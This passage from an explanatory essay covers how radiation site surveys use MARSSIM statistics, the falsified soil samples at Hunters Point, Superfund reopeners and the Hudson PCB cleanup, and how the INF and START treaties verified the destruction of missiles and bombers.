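The survey can't reveal a mistake in the model. If the modeller assumed that nobody would dig a well, and somebody does, the ground can pass every test and still give people too high a dose. EPA's *Overview of the Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Process* (2000) says the survey manual doesn't cover how to calculate these limits, but that surveyors should understand the assumptions behind them, especially the assumed size of the contaminated area.

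### The MARSSIM manual

The survey method comes from the *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote with the NRC and the Departments of Energy and Defense. Revision 1 dates from August 2000. The agencies released a draft of Revision 2 for public comment in 2021, and EPA's *Download the MARSSIM Manual and Resources* lists the final version as published in July 2026. The manual is guidance, so surveyors can depart from it if the regulator agrees.

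Surveyors first read the site's licences, operating records and earlier surveys to find out which materials people used, where, and whether anything leaked. The manual's worked example is a fictional factory that made small radioactive sources from 1978 to 1993. Cobalt-60 was the only material there with a half-life of more than 60 days. The others have decayed to almost nothing, so the surveyors test only for cobalt-60.

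They then divide the site into three classes:

| Class | What the surveyors expect | Example at the factory | How much they scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contamination that may exceed the limit, or may have done so before cleanup | Workshop floor and lower walls | All of it |
| 2 | Some contamination, but below the limit | Workshop ceiling and upper walls | Part of it |
| 3 | None, or a small fraction of the limit | Offices and lawn | A few chosen places |

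Ground that a crew has cleaned because it was over the limit stays in Class 1, since cleanup often leaves small patches behind.

This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it depends on complete records. If a worker spilled a flask on the lawn and told nobody, the lawn goes into Class 3 and gets the least attention. Surveyors should investigate an unexpectedly high reading and perhaps reclassify the area, but they will only find one if they measure in the right place.

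Next, the surveyors split each class into survey units, which pass or fail separately. They scan the surface with a moving detector and take samples or fixed readings at set points. In Class 1 and 2 areas, these points form a regular grid with a random starting point, so nobody can position the grid to avoid a contaminated patch. For soil, a crew bags and labels each sample and sends it to a laboratory. Finally, a statistical test determines whether the unit passes.

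### Presumed contaminated

Before they see any results, surveyors have to decide what to conclude if the results are unclear. They usually choose what the manual calls Scenario A, or "presumed not clean". The null hypothesis is that the unit exceeds the limit, and the unit passes only if the data reject this. In Scenario B, they presume that the unit is clean unless the data show otherwise. Scenario B is mainly useful when the limit is so close to natural background that no realistic survey could prove the unit was below it.

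The simplest test, the Sign test, is for radionuclides that don't occur naturally at the site. *MARSSIM Sign Test*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), describes how surveyors subtract each result from the limit and count the positive differences, which are the samples below the limit. If the median concentration were exactly at the limit, each sample would be as likely to fall below it as above it, like a coin toss. The unit passes if coin tosses would produce a count at least that high less than 5% of the time.

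Suppose the surveyors take four samples and all are below the limit. Four coins all land heads one time in 16, or about 6%, so the unit fails. With five samples all below the limit, the chance is one in 32, or about 3%, and the unit passes. If the surveyors had instead presumed the unit clean, they would release it even if all four samples were *above* the limit, because that result would also have a one-in-16 chance, which is too high to reject their presumption.

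Under Scenario A, therefore, an owner who takes too few samples or uses a poor detector will probably fail and have to pay for more work, whereas Scenario B would make a sloppy survey an advantage. Presuming contamination also makes sense because a wrong release is hard to undo. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC can require more cleanup later only if new information shows a significant threat to public health (see the next section).

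### How many samples

The surveyors choose two error rates. The first, α, is the chance of passing a unit whose median is at the limit. The second, β, is the chance of failing a unit that is actually clean enough. The manual's formula for the number of samples in a Sign test is:

N = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (4(p − 0.5)²)

The z values come from the normal distribution, and each is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%. The remaining term, p, is the chance that a single sample from the cleaned unit falls below the limit. It depends on how far the median is below the limit, in standard deviations of the samples.

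Take the limit of 140 becquerels per kilogram, and suppose that cleanup has brought the median down to 100 and that samples vary with a standard deviation of 40. The margin is one standard deviation, which gives p = 0.841. The formula then gives:

N = (1.645 + 1.645)² / (4 × 0.341²) = 23.2

The surveyors round this up to 24 and add 20% to get 29, because some samples will be lost or spoiled and the formula is only approximate. If cleanup had reached a median of 60, the margin would be two standard deviations, p would be 0.977, and the formula would give 11.9. Rounding up to 12 and adding 20% would make 15 samples.

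The number of samples rises steeply as the margin shrinks:

| Median after cleanup (Bq/kg) | Margin in standard deviations | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 15 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 |
| 120 | 0.5 | 89 |
| 136 | 0.1 | 2,048 |

An owner can therefore spend money on removing more soil or on laboratory work. Removing soil is often cheaper than proving that a unit just under the limit meets it, so the presumption of contamination tends to leave the ground cleaner than the limit requires.

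With 29 samples, the unit passes if at least 20 are below the limit, so it can pass with up to nine above it. With 15 samples, at least 12 have to be below.

The formula for the number of samples doesn't include the unit's area, so twenty-nine samples are enough to test the median whether the unit is a back garden or an airfield. The manual therefore recommends a maximum size for each survey unit, typically 2,000 square metres for Class 1 land.

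Many hospitals and small laboratories can skip most of these calculations. If they used only sealed sources that never leaked, small quantities, or materials that have since decayed, EPA suggests about 30 measurements per unit. The owner also certifies that no material from its activities is detectable by generally accepted survey methods.

### When the ground is naturally radioactive

Uranium and radium occur in ordinary soil, and some detectors count all radiation without identifying its source. The surveyors then need a reference area, which is similar ground or a similar building that the site's activities never affected. They compare the two with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test:

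1. Take measurements in the survey unit and the reference area.
2. Add the limit to every reference measurement. These now represent a place contaminated exactly up to the limit.
3. Put all the measurements in one list and rank them from lowest to highest.
4. Add up the ranks of the reference measurements. If the sum is high enough, the survey unit is convincingly below background plus the limit, and it passes.

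In the factory example, the surveyors took ten readings in a workshop unit and ten in a similar building next door, which served as the reference. The workshop averaged 2,185 counts per minute and the reference building 287. The difference is 1,898, just under the limit of 1,900. The ranks of the reference readings added up to 99, and the workshop unit needed more than 127 to pass, so it failed.

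The data hardly settle whether contamination above the limit caused the failure, which is EPA's explanation. The workshop's own ranks added up to 111, which is also short of 127, so surveyors who had presumed the workshop clean, with the same limit and error rate, would have released it on the same 20 readings.

### Hot spots between the samples

Passing the test doesn't rule out a small, highly contaminated patch. Suppose 28 of the 29 soil samples contain 60 becquerels per kilogram and the last one contains 2,000. The unit easily passes the Sign test, which counts how many samples are above the limit of 140 and ignores how far above it they are. The average, 127, is also below the limit, although one sample is 14 times the limit. PNNL's *Design MARSSIM Sign Test* notes that the test is about the median, and is only an approximate test of the average when the contamination is lopsided. Contamination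 is usually lopsided after a cleanup that missed a patch.

The patch might also lie where nobody took a sample. On a triangular grid, the distance between neighbouring points is:

L = √(A / (0.866 × n))

With 29 samples on a triangular grid covering 2,000 square metres, neighbouring points are about 8.9 metres apart. A circular patch of contamination ten metres across could fit between the points, and the grid would miss a patch four metres across 82% of the time.

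Surveyors scan for such patches by moving a detector over the whole of a Class 1 area, at about half a metre per second in the manual's example, and stopping where the count rises. A small patch can exceed the wide-area limit without giving anyone more than 25 millirem a year, because a person spends only part of the day near it and only part of the garden grows on it. The modeller therefore calculates a second, higher limit for small areas. Comparing individual readings with this limit is called the elevated-measurement comparison.

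The scan has to be able to detect hot spots that fit between the sampling points. At the factory, the grid left gaps of 13.9 square metres, and for a patch of that size the limit rose from 1,900 to 2,700 counts per minute. The surveyors checked that their scanner could detect a patch at that level. If it couldn't, they would have had to add samples until the gaps were small enough. The highest reading was 2,504, below the 2,700 limit even with natural background included, so the unit showed no sign of a hot spot and failed only because contamination was too high across the whole floor. In the soil example, the sample at 2,000 becquerels per kilogram would trigger an investigation, however clean the other 28 were.

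Scanning works well for cobalt-60, whose gamma rays pass through a fair amount of soil. It works much less well for materials that emit only alpha particles, which travel a few centimetres in air and which a thin layer of soil stops completely. Deeply buried material is hard to detect by scanning, whatever it emits. The manual covers surfaces, historically the top 15 centimetres of soil. A white paper for the NRC by the contractor SC&A (2022) found several gaps in the guidance for anything deeper, including the lack of a definition of a hot spot below ground.

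### Swapped soil at Hunters Point

From 1948 to 1969, a Navy laboratory at the Hunters Point shipyard in San Francisco studied the effects of radiation and decontaminated ships from atomic weapons tests. The shipyard joined the federal Superfund list of highly polluted sites in 1989, and the city planned to build thousands of homes there. According to the trade magazine ENR, the engineering firm Tetra Tech EC did radiological cleanup there between 2003 and 2014. Its contracts were worth $261 million.

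The crews took soil from marked survey units and sent it to a laboratory in labelled bags. If a sample was too radioactive, they had to remove more soil and test again until every sample passed, so a bad result meant more work for the people who collected the samples.

Two supervisors, Justin Hubbard and Stephen Rolfe, got around this. According to *Radiation Control Technician Supervisors Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Hubbard drove a company truck to an area outside the survey unit and filled a bucket with clean dirt. He put the dirt in sample bags with bar code stickers that gave the wrong location. He admitted switching samples for four survey units on a single day, 31 May 2012. Rolfe admitted that he told his team about 20 times that year to fetch clean dirt.

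The laboratory could have measured every bag perfectly and still produced worthless results, because each bag's chain of custody began with a false entry about where the dirt came from. The bar codes made this harder to notice because they made the records look orderly. They could confirm that the laboratory had tested the bag from the truck, but not where the dirt had been collected.

The Sign test made the false results look more convincing. Suppose a crew fills all 29 bags from the same clean spot, and every sample comes back below the limit. If the unit's median were really at the limit, properly collected samples would all fall below it by chance only about once in 537 million surveys. The test would reject contamination with very high confidence, although nobody had sampled the unit. Its 5% error rate accounts for bad luck in where the grid falls, but not for a supervisor substituting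 clean samples. Taking more samples wouldn't help, since the same crew would collect them.

A second crew that answers to someone else would help. The manual provides for confirmatory surveys, in which a third party repeats a limited number of measurements. Suppose that a contractor has faked 20 of 200 survey units. By the IAEA's formula for checking containers, an outside team that resamples 28 units at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of the fakes. The team would notice a fake only if the real soil differed from the reported results, but a fake matters less if the soil is harmless enough to match them. Someone could also check the original data for samples that are suspiciously alike, since samples from one bucket should resemble each other more closely than samples from a 2,000-square-metre field.

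In 2012 the Navy caught Tetra Tech mishandling samples and falsifying data, and NBC Bay Area made this public in 2014. In 2016 a former technician, Anthony Smith, told the station that supervisors had ordered him to swap samples. Hubbard and Rolfe pleaded guilty in 2017 to falsifying records. In 2018 a judge sentenced each of them to eight months in prison and fined them $10,000 and $2,000.

People still disagree about how far the fraud went. In ENR's *Tetra Tech-U.S. Cleanup Dispute in San Francisco Grows*, Tetra Tech argued that the claims against it came mainly from what two former employees did in 2012, and that it had investigated and dealt with the problem. The federal government joined the whistleblowers' lawsuits in October 2018. According to the Justice Department, the suits also alleged that Tetra Tech had falsified radiation surveys of buildings, and the government's complaint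 accused corporate managers of directing the fraud. SF Weekly reported that year that the EPA considered as much as 97% of the company's data suspect, though that figure may cover only one part of the site.

The difference between the accounts hardly matters to anyone relying on the surveys. If a few supervisors faked an unknown share of the samples, nobody can tell from the files which results are genuine. Mission Local (2026) reports that the Navy had to retest much of the shipyard.

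In January 2025 Tetra Tech agreed to pay $97 million, made up of $57 million for the false claims and $40 million under the Superfund law. Judge James Donato refused to approve the $57 million part that November, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Tetra Tech EC, Inc*. He approved it in August 2026, nearly 13 years after the first whistleblower suit. Seven former workers will share almost $12 million of it.

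In the same month, Donato ruled that Tetra Tech was not liable for the economic losses of more than 300 homeowners at Parcel A, the only finished residential section, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Judge Says Federal Law Protects Navy Contractor In Botched Hunters Point Shipyard*. The government could recover money over Tetra Tech's false surveys, but the homeowners had no contract with the company.

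The Navy was still finding radioactive material in spring 2026. In June, *'Rogue Employee' Linked to Unauthorized Radiological Cache at US Navy Shipyard* (Eastman, 2026) described about 200 radiological items, including samples of uranium and thorium, in a locked cabinet at the shipyard, where even an honest soil survey would have missed them. The cleanup may take another ten years.

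## Closing and reopening environmental cleanups

The faked samples at Hunters Point were discovered while the Navy still owned most of the land and was responsible for cleaning it. Such a discovery causes more trouble after the government has certified a cleanup as finished and promised not to sue the polluter again. In the United States, the government usually makes that promise under the Superfund law (the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, or CERCLA), which requires polluters to pay for cleaning up contaminated sites.

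### The promise not to sue

In a typical settlement, EPA chooses the remedy, the company agrees to carry it out, and a court approves the deal as a consent decree. In return, the company gets a *covenant not to sue*, the government's promise not to bring another case over the same pollution. According to the U.S. Code's *Settlements*, the promise covers future liability only once the government certifies that the cleanup is complete, so the certificate can be worth a lot of money.

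The government's promise not to sue nearly always has exceptions, called reopeners. EPA (1987) defined a reopener as a provision that reserves the agency's right to require more work from a company despite that promise. Since 1986, Congress has required most settlements to include a reopener that lets the government sue again over conditions it didn't know about when it certified the work.

A company can avoid this reopener by destroying the waste so thoroughly that neither it nor any by-product poses a significant foreseeable risk. The government must then leave the reopener out of the covenant for that part of the cleanup. Companies that contributed very little of the pollution can also avoid it, as can others in "extraordinary circumstances". As a general principle, the U.S. Code grants a more complete covenant for a more permanent remedy. This seems right, because more can go wrong with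 waste buried under a cap than with waste that has been incinerated.

Removing a site from the National Priorities List, the official list of Superfund sites, is a separate step. EPA does this, with the state's agreement, when it thinks no more cleanup is necessary. Removal makes the land easier to sell, but it doesn't give the polluter immunity, and EPA can reopen the cleanup if conditions change. EPA took Parcel A, the residential section of Hunters Point, off the list in 1999. In 2018 state surveyors found a radioactive deck marker from a ship buried there.

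### Reviews every five years

If a remedy leaves too much contamination for people to use the site without restrictions, EPA has to review it at least every five years. Reviewers ask whether the remedy works as planned, whether the assumptions behind it still hold, and whether anything else has come to light. They then choose one of five ratings:

- *Protective*: the risks are under control and should stay that way.
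- *Short-term Protective*: the risks are under control now, but may not stay that way.
- *Will be Protective*: the remedy should control the risks eventually.
- *Protectiveness Deferred*: EPA doesn't have enough information to decide.
- *Not Protective*: the risks are not under control, and the current remedy won't fix that.

A company can therefore hold a certificate of completion for a site that EPA hasn't yet found to be safe, as General Electric (GE) does for the upper Hudson River.

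### General Electric and the Hudson

For 30 years ending in 1977, GE dumped more than a million pounds of PCBs into the Hudson, according to WAMC's *Environmental groups condemn EPA review on Hudson River PCBs* (2025). PCBs are industrial chemicals that cause cancer and damage the immune and nervous systems. GE used them to make electrical capacitors at two riverside factories in upstate New York. The chemicals settled into the riverbed and built up in fish. The Superfund site now stretches nearly 200 miles, to the southern tip of Manhattan.

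In 2002 EPA decided that GE should dredge the most contaminated sediment from the upper Hudson and leave the rest to recover naturally. GE agreed to the work in a 2006 consent decree and dredged in 2009 and from 2011 to 2015. EPA's *Final Third Five-Year Review Report for the Hudson River PCBs Superfund Site* (2025) puts the total at 2.7 million cubic yards of sediment, close to the planned volume. But the sediment contained about 156,000 kilograms of PCBs, more than twice the 69,800 kilograms EPA had expected to remove.

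EPA counts this as a success because GE removed 76% of the PCBs in the upper river and the plan had assumed 65%. But the same figures imply that the riverbed originally held about 205,000 kilograms, nearly double the plan's estimate. So although GE removed a larger share than planned, about 49,000 kilograms remained after the dredging, compared with the roughly 38,000 the plan would have left.

On 11 April 2019 EPA announced that its second five-year review of the river had deferred a decision on whether the remedy was protective, because it had too few years of fish data. The same day, it announced that it had given GE a "Certification of Completion of the Remedial Action". The certificate confirmed that GE had properly carried out the dredging, capping and habitat restoration, at a reported cost of more than $1.7 billion. EPA (2019) stressed that the certificate was not based on the review.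 In NIST's terms for erased drives, EPA had verified the operation but had not validated the result.

This was the second of three certificates that GE can request. EPA expects it to be more than fifty years before the third, for all work under the decree, is available. Until then, GE has to keep monitoring the river and maintaining the caps. The covenant also doesn't cover the upper river's floodplain or any of the lower Hudson.

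### New York's lawsuit

New York State sued EPA in August 2019. The state attorney general's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Other Relief* based its argument on the law's requirement that a cleanup assure protection of health and the environment. The covenant can't take effect until the cleanup is complete. The state argued that EPA therefore had to find the river Protective first, and EPA had made no such finding.

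The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York dismissed *State of New York v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* in 2021. Judge David Hurd found the state's reading of the law "not entirely implausible" but thought EPA's was reasonable too. Under the law, a remedy "shall attain" protection, but there is no deadline, so dredging can be finished years before the river is safe. EPA must also consider how complete and reliable a remedy is before offering a covenant, which Hurd thought would have little point if every covenant had to wait until the site was safe.

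The 2006 decree was an even bigger obstacle for the state. Its definition of "remedial action" excluded monitoring, and it stated that EPA "will" certify the action once GE had performed it, which in Hurd's view left EPA no choice. New York had commented on the decree in 2006 but had not contested its terms, so it had missed its chance to argue about what "complete" should mean.

Hurd relied on *Chevron* deference in reading the statute. Under that doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024, so another judge might now read the statute differently, though the wording of the decree would still be an obstacle to ruling the other way.

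The state also worried that the reopener was weaker than it looked. EPA can use it only if it discovers conditions or receives information that it didn't previously know about, and then decides that the remedy isn't protective. New York alleged that EPA already knew by 2019 that PCB levels were higher than expected, so GE could argue that this information wasn't new. Hurd answered that EPA could move from "deferred" to "not protective" only on the basis of new data, which would satisfy the clause. EPA takes a similar view, and adds that it can weigh new information together with earlier samples. Nobody has tested this in court. But as the state noticed, when a reopener covers unknown conditions, a problem that the regulator knows about and tolerates when it signs becomes harder to raise later.

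### What the fish show

EPA finished its third review in January 2025 and deferred the decision again. In the upper river, the average PCB level in the kinds of fish people catch was 0.71 milligrams per kilogram in 2021 and 0.58 in 2022. The first target was 0.4, which EPA's models had predicted the fish would reach in 2020, five years after dredging.

The table shows when the average would reach each target if it fell steadily from the 2022 level. The monitoring programme was designed around a 5% annual decline, and 8% is the middle of the range EPA estimated for surface sediment in 2002.

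| Target (mg/kg) | Safe for someone who eats half a pound | Predicted in 2002 | At 5% a year | At 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Every two months | 2020 | 2029 | 2026 |
| 0.2 | Every month | 2031 | 2043 | 2035 |
| 0.05 | Every week | Decades later | 2070 | 2051 |

These dates are rough, since they start from a single year's fish and EPA expects the decline to slow, but they show why the rate matters. EPA designed the monitoring to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% annual decline after ten years, so even if the river is recovering at that rate, there is a one-in-five chance that the data won't detect it.

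GE's *EPA Issues Final Version of Third Five-Year Review Report on Hudson* (2025) agrees that EPA needs more data and says the remedy is performing generally as expected. Scenic Hudson's *Environmental Groups Condemn EPA's Final Review of the Hudson Superfund Site* (2025) accuses EPA of ignoring its own data. That press release lists Pete Lopez as a contact, and he ran EPA's regional office when it issued GE's certificate.

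I agree with the critics that the first target date has passed and PCB levels in the fish missed the target. Unclear evidence has twice postponed the decision on the Hudson, whereas a surveyor deciding whether to release a former nuclear site would have to fail it if the evidence were unclear. EPA (2025) promised an addendum with a decision by 2027. In April 2026, EPA's *Hudson River PCBs Superfund Site* page still didn't list the addendum.

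### Late reviews and missing restrictions

The third Hudson five-year review came five years and nine months after the second. EPA had fallen behind on these reviews before. In 1999 its inspector general found that the backlog of overdue reviews had nearly tripled since a 1995 audit. A 2006 audit found that EPA had improved the process but needed to improve it further.

Between reviews, safety often depends on *institutional controls*, which are legal limits on how people use a site, such as a ban on digging through a cap. EPA required these controls to be in place before a cleanup was finished, but GAO reported in 2005 that they often were not at the Superfund sites it examined.

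The Hudson has the same problem. Upstream of the dredged area, caps dating from 1991 cover contaminated former riverbed. The cleanup plan for that land set no limits on its future use. In 2025 EPA was still trying to find out who owned the land so that it could impose limits, and was relying on fences in the meantime. It rated this part of the site Short-term Protective. No one had restricted anchoring over the 107 acres of caps that GE placed on the riverbed during dredging, either.

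The main protection for people who fish is a state rule against keeping anything they catch in the upper river. EPA calls the rule effective "when followed". GE has paid for a programme to publicise the fishing advice, and EPA expected that money to run out by the end of 2025.

### The NRC's stricter test for reopening

The NRC offers nuclear companies more finality. Under the rule in the eCFR, once a site has met the release criteria and the licence has ended, the NRC will require more cleanup only if it concludes from new information that the site did not in fact meet the criteria and that the remaining radioactivity could pose a "significant threat to public health and safety".

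To reopen the Hudson cleanup, EPA needs new information and a finding that the remedy isn't protective. The NRC's test is harder to meet because the agency must show that the contamination is a significant threat. Suppose a company releases a site at 25 millirem a year, and a later survey finds that the true dose is 30. The site failed the criteria, but the NRC probably wouldn't reopen it, because 5 extra millirem is tiny compared with the 300 or so that Americans get from natural sources each year. The NRC would have to meet the same test even if a contractor had swapped the soil samples.

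This is easier to defend for the NRC than it would be for EPA. A site released for any use has already met a strict limit without depending on caps or fences, so less can fail later. But the NRC's decision doesn't bind EPA, which could still act under the Superfund law. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, EPA generally defers to the NRC, and the two consult when contamination exceeds certain levels.

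### When the standard changes

A cleanup can also fail because scientists learn that a chemical nobody measured is dangerous. This happened at many sites with PFAS, a large family of chemicals used in firefighting foam and non-stick coatings. Air Force crews had sprayed the foam in training for decades, but the cleanups of their bases focused on fuel and solvents.

EPA added Pease, a former air base in New Hampshire, to the Superfund list in 1990, and the site became a business park while cleanup went on. In 2014, tests on one of its drinking-water wells found about 2,500 parts per trillion of PFOS, a common type of PFAS. EPA's provisional advice at the time was no more than 200. The city of Portsmouth shut the well, and the next year EPA ordered the Air Force to treat the groundwater.

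EPA then lowered the acceptable level twice. In 2016 it advised a maximum of 70 parts per trillion for PFOS and a related chemical, PFOA, combined. In 2024 it set a legal limit of 4 parts per trillion for each. A well that stayed at 50 parts per trillion of PFOS would have passed in 2010 and 2016 but would now be at more than twelve times the limit.

The Defense Department has had to investigate more than 700 installations for PFAS. Many of those installations never had a finished cleanup, so the number gives an idea of the scale of the problem but isn't a count of reopened cleanups. In 2024 EPA designated PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which lets it make private companies pay for cleaning them up.

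EPA's ability to reopen an old settlement over PFAS depends partly on when it certified the cleanup. In 1995 EPA knew very little about these chemicals, so a PFAS discovery at a site certified then would probably count as new information. A company with a certificate from 2015 could argue that EPA already knew about the hazard and chose not to test for it.

### Who should carry the risk

Goldberg Segalla's *Reopener Alert*, a law firm's advice to companies, argues that newly identified chemicals make reopeners even more unsettling. A company that has spent years and perhaps a billion dollars on a cleanup wants to be finished with it, and so do its lenders and insurers. If the government can reopen the case whenever the science changes, the company has less reason to settle early and more reason to spend money on lawyers. That delays the cleanup, which is bad for the neighbours too.

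The argument has limits. Even a covenant with reopeners protects a company that settles from being sued again over what the government already knew, and a company that refuses to settle gets no covenant. Since 2002, a developer who investigates land before buying it and then respects the restrictions on its use has had a separate defence against liability for the previous owner's pollution. The government can therefore reopen a case against the polluter without making the land impossible to sell.

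Residents are in a weaker position. They had no part in the settlement, and they can't put a price on a chemical that nobody has identified. If contamination is discovered later and the polluter doesn't pay to clean it up, either taxpayers pay or the residents live with the contamination. This is a good reason to keep the polluter, who profited from the factory, liable for unknown risks.

A reopener is useful only while a solvent company exists to enforce it against. GE will not receive its last certificate for at least half a century, and it has split into three companies since 2019.

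## Destroying missiles and bombers under the INF and START treaties

EPA can sue a polluter that fails to finish a cleanup, but no court can make a nuclear power destroy the missiles it has agreed to destroy. If one country catches the other cheating, it can do little except complain or leave the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore sent inspectors to watch each other's crews destroy the missiles, and agreed on methods that would be hard to undo.

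Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. According to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, both countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers and support equipment, within three years. The treaty covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so inspectors didn't have to tell them apart. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists 1,846 as Soviet and 846 as American.

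### Counting the missiles

Each country first declared how many missiles and launchers it had and where it kept them, then updated the figures every six months. In the summer of 1988, inspectors visited the declared sites and counted what was there. Later they watched the destruction, checked that emptied bases had closed, and made short-notice visits to see whether any missiles had come back.

These visits tested whether the declaration was correct, but did much less to show that it was complete, because inspectors could go only to listed sites. For anything else, each country relied on satellites and spies. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, a type the Soviet Union was supposed to be eliminating, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too. The Soviet Union said it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty, so they were no longer its to declare.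 Inspectors could not have found them, because none was at a listed site.

### Watching the factory gate

Destroying all the declared missiles would have achieved little if a factory could secretly replace them. The main concern was a plant at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, which had assembled the SS-20, the most important Soviet missile covered by the INF treaty. The plant still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from the outside, so an SS-20 might have left the plant labelled as an SS-25.

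Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived at Votkinsk and watched the gate day and night. They could stop any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 and check its cargo, and from 1990 they had an X-ray machine to look inside missile canisters. That March, the plant shipped missiles without letting the inspectors scan them, which caused a serious dispute. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

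This was feasible because missiles are large, hard to make and hard to maintain in secret. An SS-20 was about 16 metres long and weighed more than 30 tonnes. Making one required a specialized factory, of which there were only a few, so a small team at one gate could check everything a plant shipped. A country could still hide missiles it had already built, but keeping them useful would take trained crews, launchers and occasional test flights, and the other side might notice any of these. Destroying a missile also left one fewer in the world, because its owner couldn't have quickly made a spare copy.

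### How to destroy a missile

The rules for destruction are in the treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online. For an SS-20, the procedure went roughly like this:

1. The owner could remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance parts before the missile reached the elimination site.
2. Immediately before destruction, an inspector from the other country confirmed the type and number of items, and could look inside the canister.
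3. The crew either blew up the missile in its canister or burned its stages. Inspectors had to watch a burning stage continuously until it was finished.
4. The crew burned, crushed, flattened or blew up any fuel, nozzles and motor casings that survived, and crushed or flattened the front section.
5. A representative of the owner and the leader of the inspection team both confirmed the result in writing.

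The inspectors identified each missile at the destruction site just before it was destroyed, which left very little time for anyone to swap it. Unlike most certificates for erased drives, the final document needed the signature of someone who worked for the owner's main adversary.

Crews cut up other equipment with saws and torches. They cut the airframe of a ground-launched cruise missile in two lengthwise and severed its wings and tail. They had to cut a launcher's lifting mechanism into two roughly equal pieces, away from any *assembly joint* (a place where the manufacturer had joined two parts), because pieces separated at a joint could be bolted back together. Soviet crews also had to cut at least 78 centimetres off the back of an SS-20 launcher's chassis. The vehicle could still do other work, and START I, a later treaty on long-range weapons, explicitly banned attaching anything that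 would lengthen a shortened chassis again.

The protocol also allowed the countries to destroy missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union got rid of 72 SS-20s this way. An inspector checked the missile type before each launch, every stage had to ignite, and at least six hours had to pass between launches. To stop the owner from using the launches as flight tests, the rules banned collecting data from them, except unencrypted data for range safety. Each country could also put up to 15 missiles on display after removing the fuel, which is how a Washington museum came to show an SS-20 next to an American Pershing II.

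Because the warhead device was removed in the first step, the two countries eliminated systems for delivering nuclear weapons but could keep the weapons themselves. The United States reused warheads from its Pershing IIs in bombs dropped from aircraft. Dismantling the warheads would have required a different kind of inspection, since neither country wanted the other to learn how its warheads were built.

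The treaty also couldn't remove the ability to build new missiles. Its regular inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) recounts that the United States later accused Russia of developing and deploying a banned missile, and that the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice that it would withdraw. Sixteen days after the treaty lapsed, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

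### Bombers in the desert

START I, which George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited the long-range weapons that the INF Treaty had left alone: intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. Its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (also on the FAS site) specifies three cuts for a bomber:

- The crew severs the tail section from the fuselage, at a place that is "obviously not an assembly joint". From this point the aircraft no longer counts towards the treaty's limits.
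- The crew separates the wings from the fuselage, anywhere and by any method.
- The crew cuts the rest of the fuselage in two, within the area where the wings were attached.

The third cut goes through the part of the aircraft that carries the wings' load, so a repair would be extremely difficult. At an air base in Arizona, crews made many of the cuts to B-52s by dropping a heavy steel blade from a crane.

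The whole process had to take place in view of satellites, and the pieces then had to stay visible for another 90 days unless inspectors examined them sooner. A satellite might miss a day's work, or pass over while the site was under cloud, but three months gave the other country many chances to photograph the wreckage, and a bomber in four or five pieces is easy to recognize from orbit.

The same principle applied to silos. Crews had to excavate a silo to a depth of at least eight metres, or destroy it with explosives to a depth of at least six, and leave the hole open for 90 days. Satellites could verify this without inspectors. Missiles that travelled on trucks or trains could be moved and looked much alike, so START I required inspectors on site to check each missile's unique identifier before its destruction.

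Detailed rules like these sometimes don't fit a new design. *START I*, an American legal analysis, records that there was no agreed procedure for eliminating a bomber without a tail section. The B-2 stealth bomber has no tail, so a joint commission would have had to agree where to cut one before the United States could remove it from the count that way.

### Tubes that could reopen

Cutting up a bomber is wasteful if its owner still wants it for conventional missions. The 2010 New START treaty therefore allowed the United States and Russia to convert a bomber or launcher so that it could no longer use nuclear weapons, after which it stopped counting towards the treaty's limits. A country that did this was claiming that the item had lost a capability rather than that it was gone, and the two countries never fully agreed on whether the converted items had lost that capability.

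The United States sealed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, for a total of 56. It also converted B-52H bombers. Developments Today's *Post-Treaty Nuclear Posture Shift* describes how technicians removed the switches that enable nuclear codes, disconnected certain cables and installed plates to block nuclear use. In 2018 Russia announced that it couldn't confirm the conversion of the 56 tubes or of 41 B-52Hs. (The US Air Force usually refers to 30 converted aircraft. The difference is probably bombers in storage.)

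The dispute mattered because the United States was already at the limit of 800 launchers and bombers in September 2022, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023). Counting the disputed tubes and bombers would have brought the total to 897.

American officials based their case on the treaty's wording, which required a converted tube to be incapable of launching a missile but didn't require the change to be permanent. The treaty also offered a choice of procedures, one of which was to remove the gas generator that pushes the missile out of the tube. Technicians had removed the generators and bolted the covers shut. If Russia suspected that the navy had reversed the work, it could send inspectors.

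Russian officials pointed to another requirement, that the other country must be able to confirm the result. They argued that Russia couldn't confirm it, since a crew might unbolt the cover and put the generator back. The United States could have used another procedure on the treaty's list, which was to make the tube too short or too narrow for any of its missiles. But Russia may be partly to blame for the loose rules, because it had reportedly complained about the cost of the stricter ones in START I.

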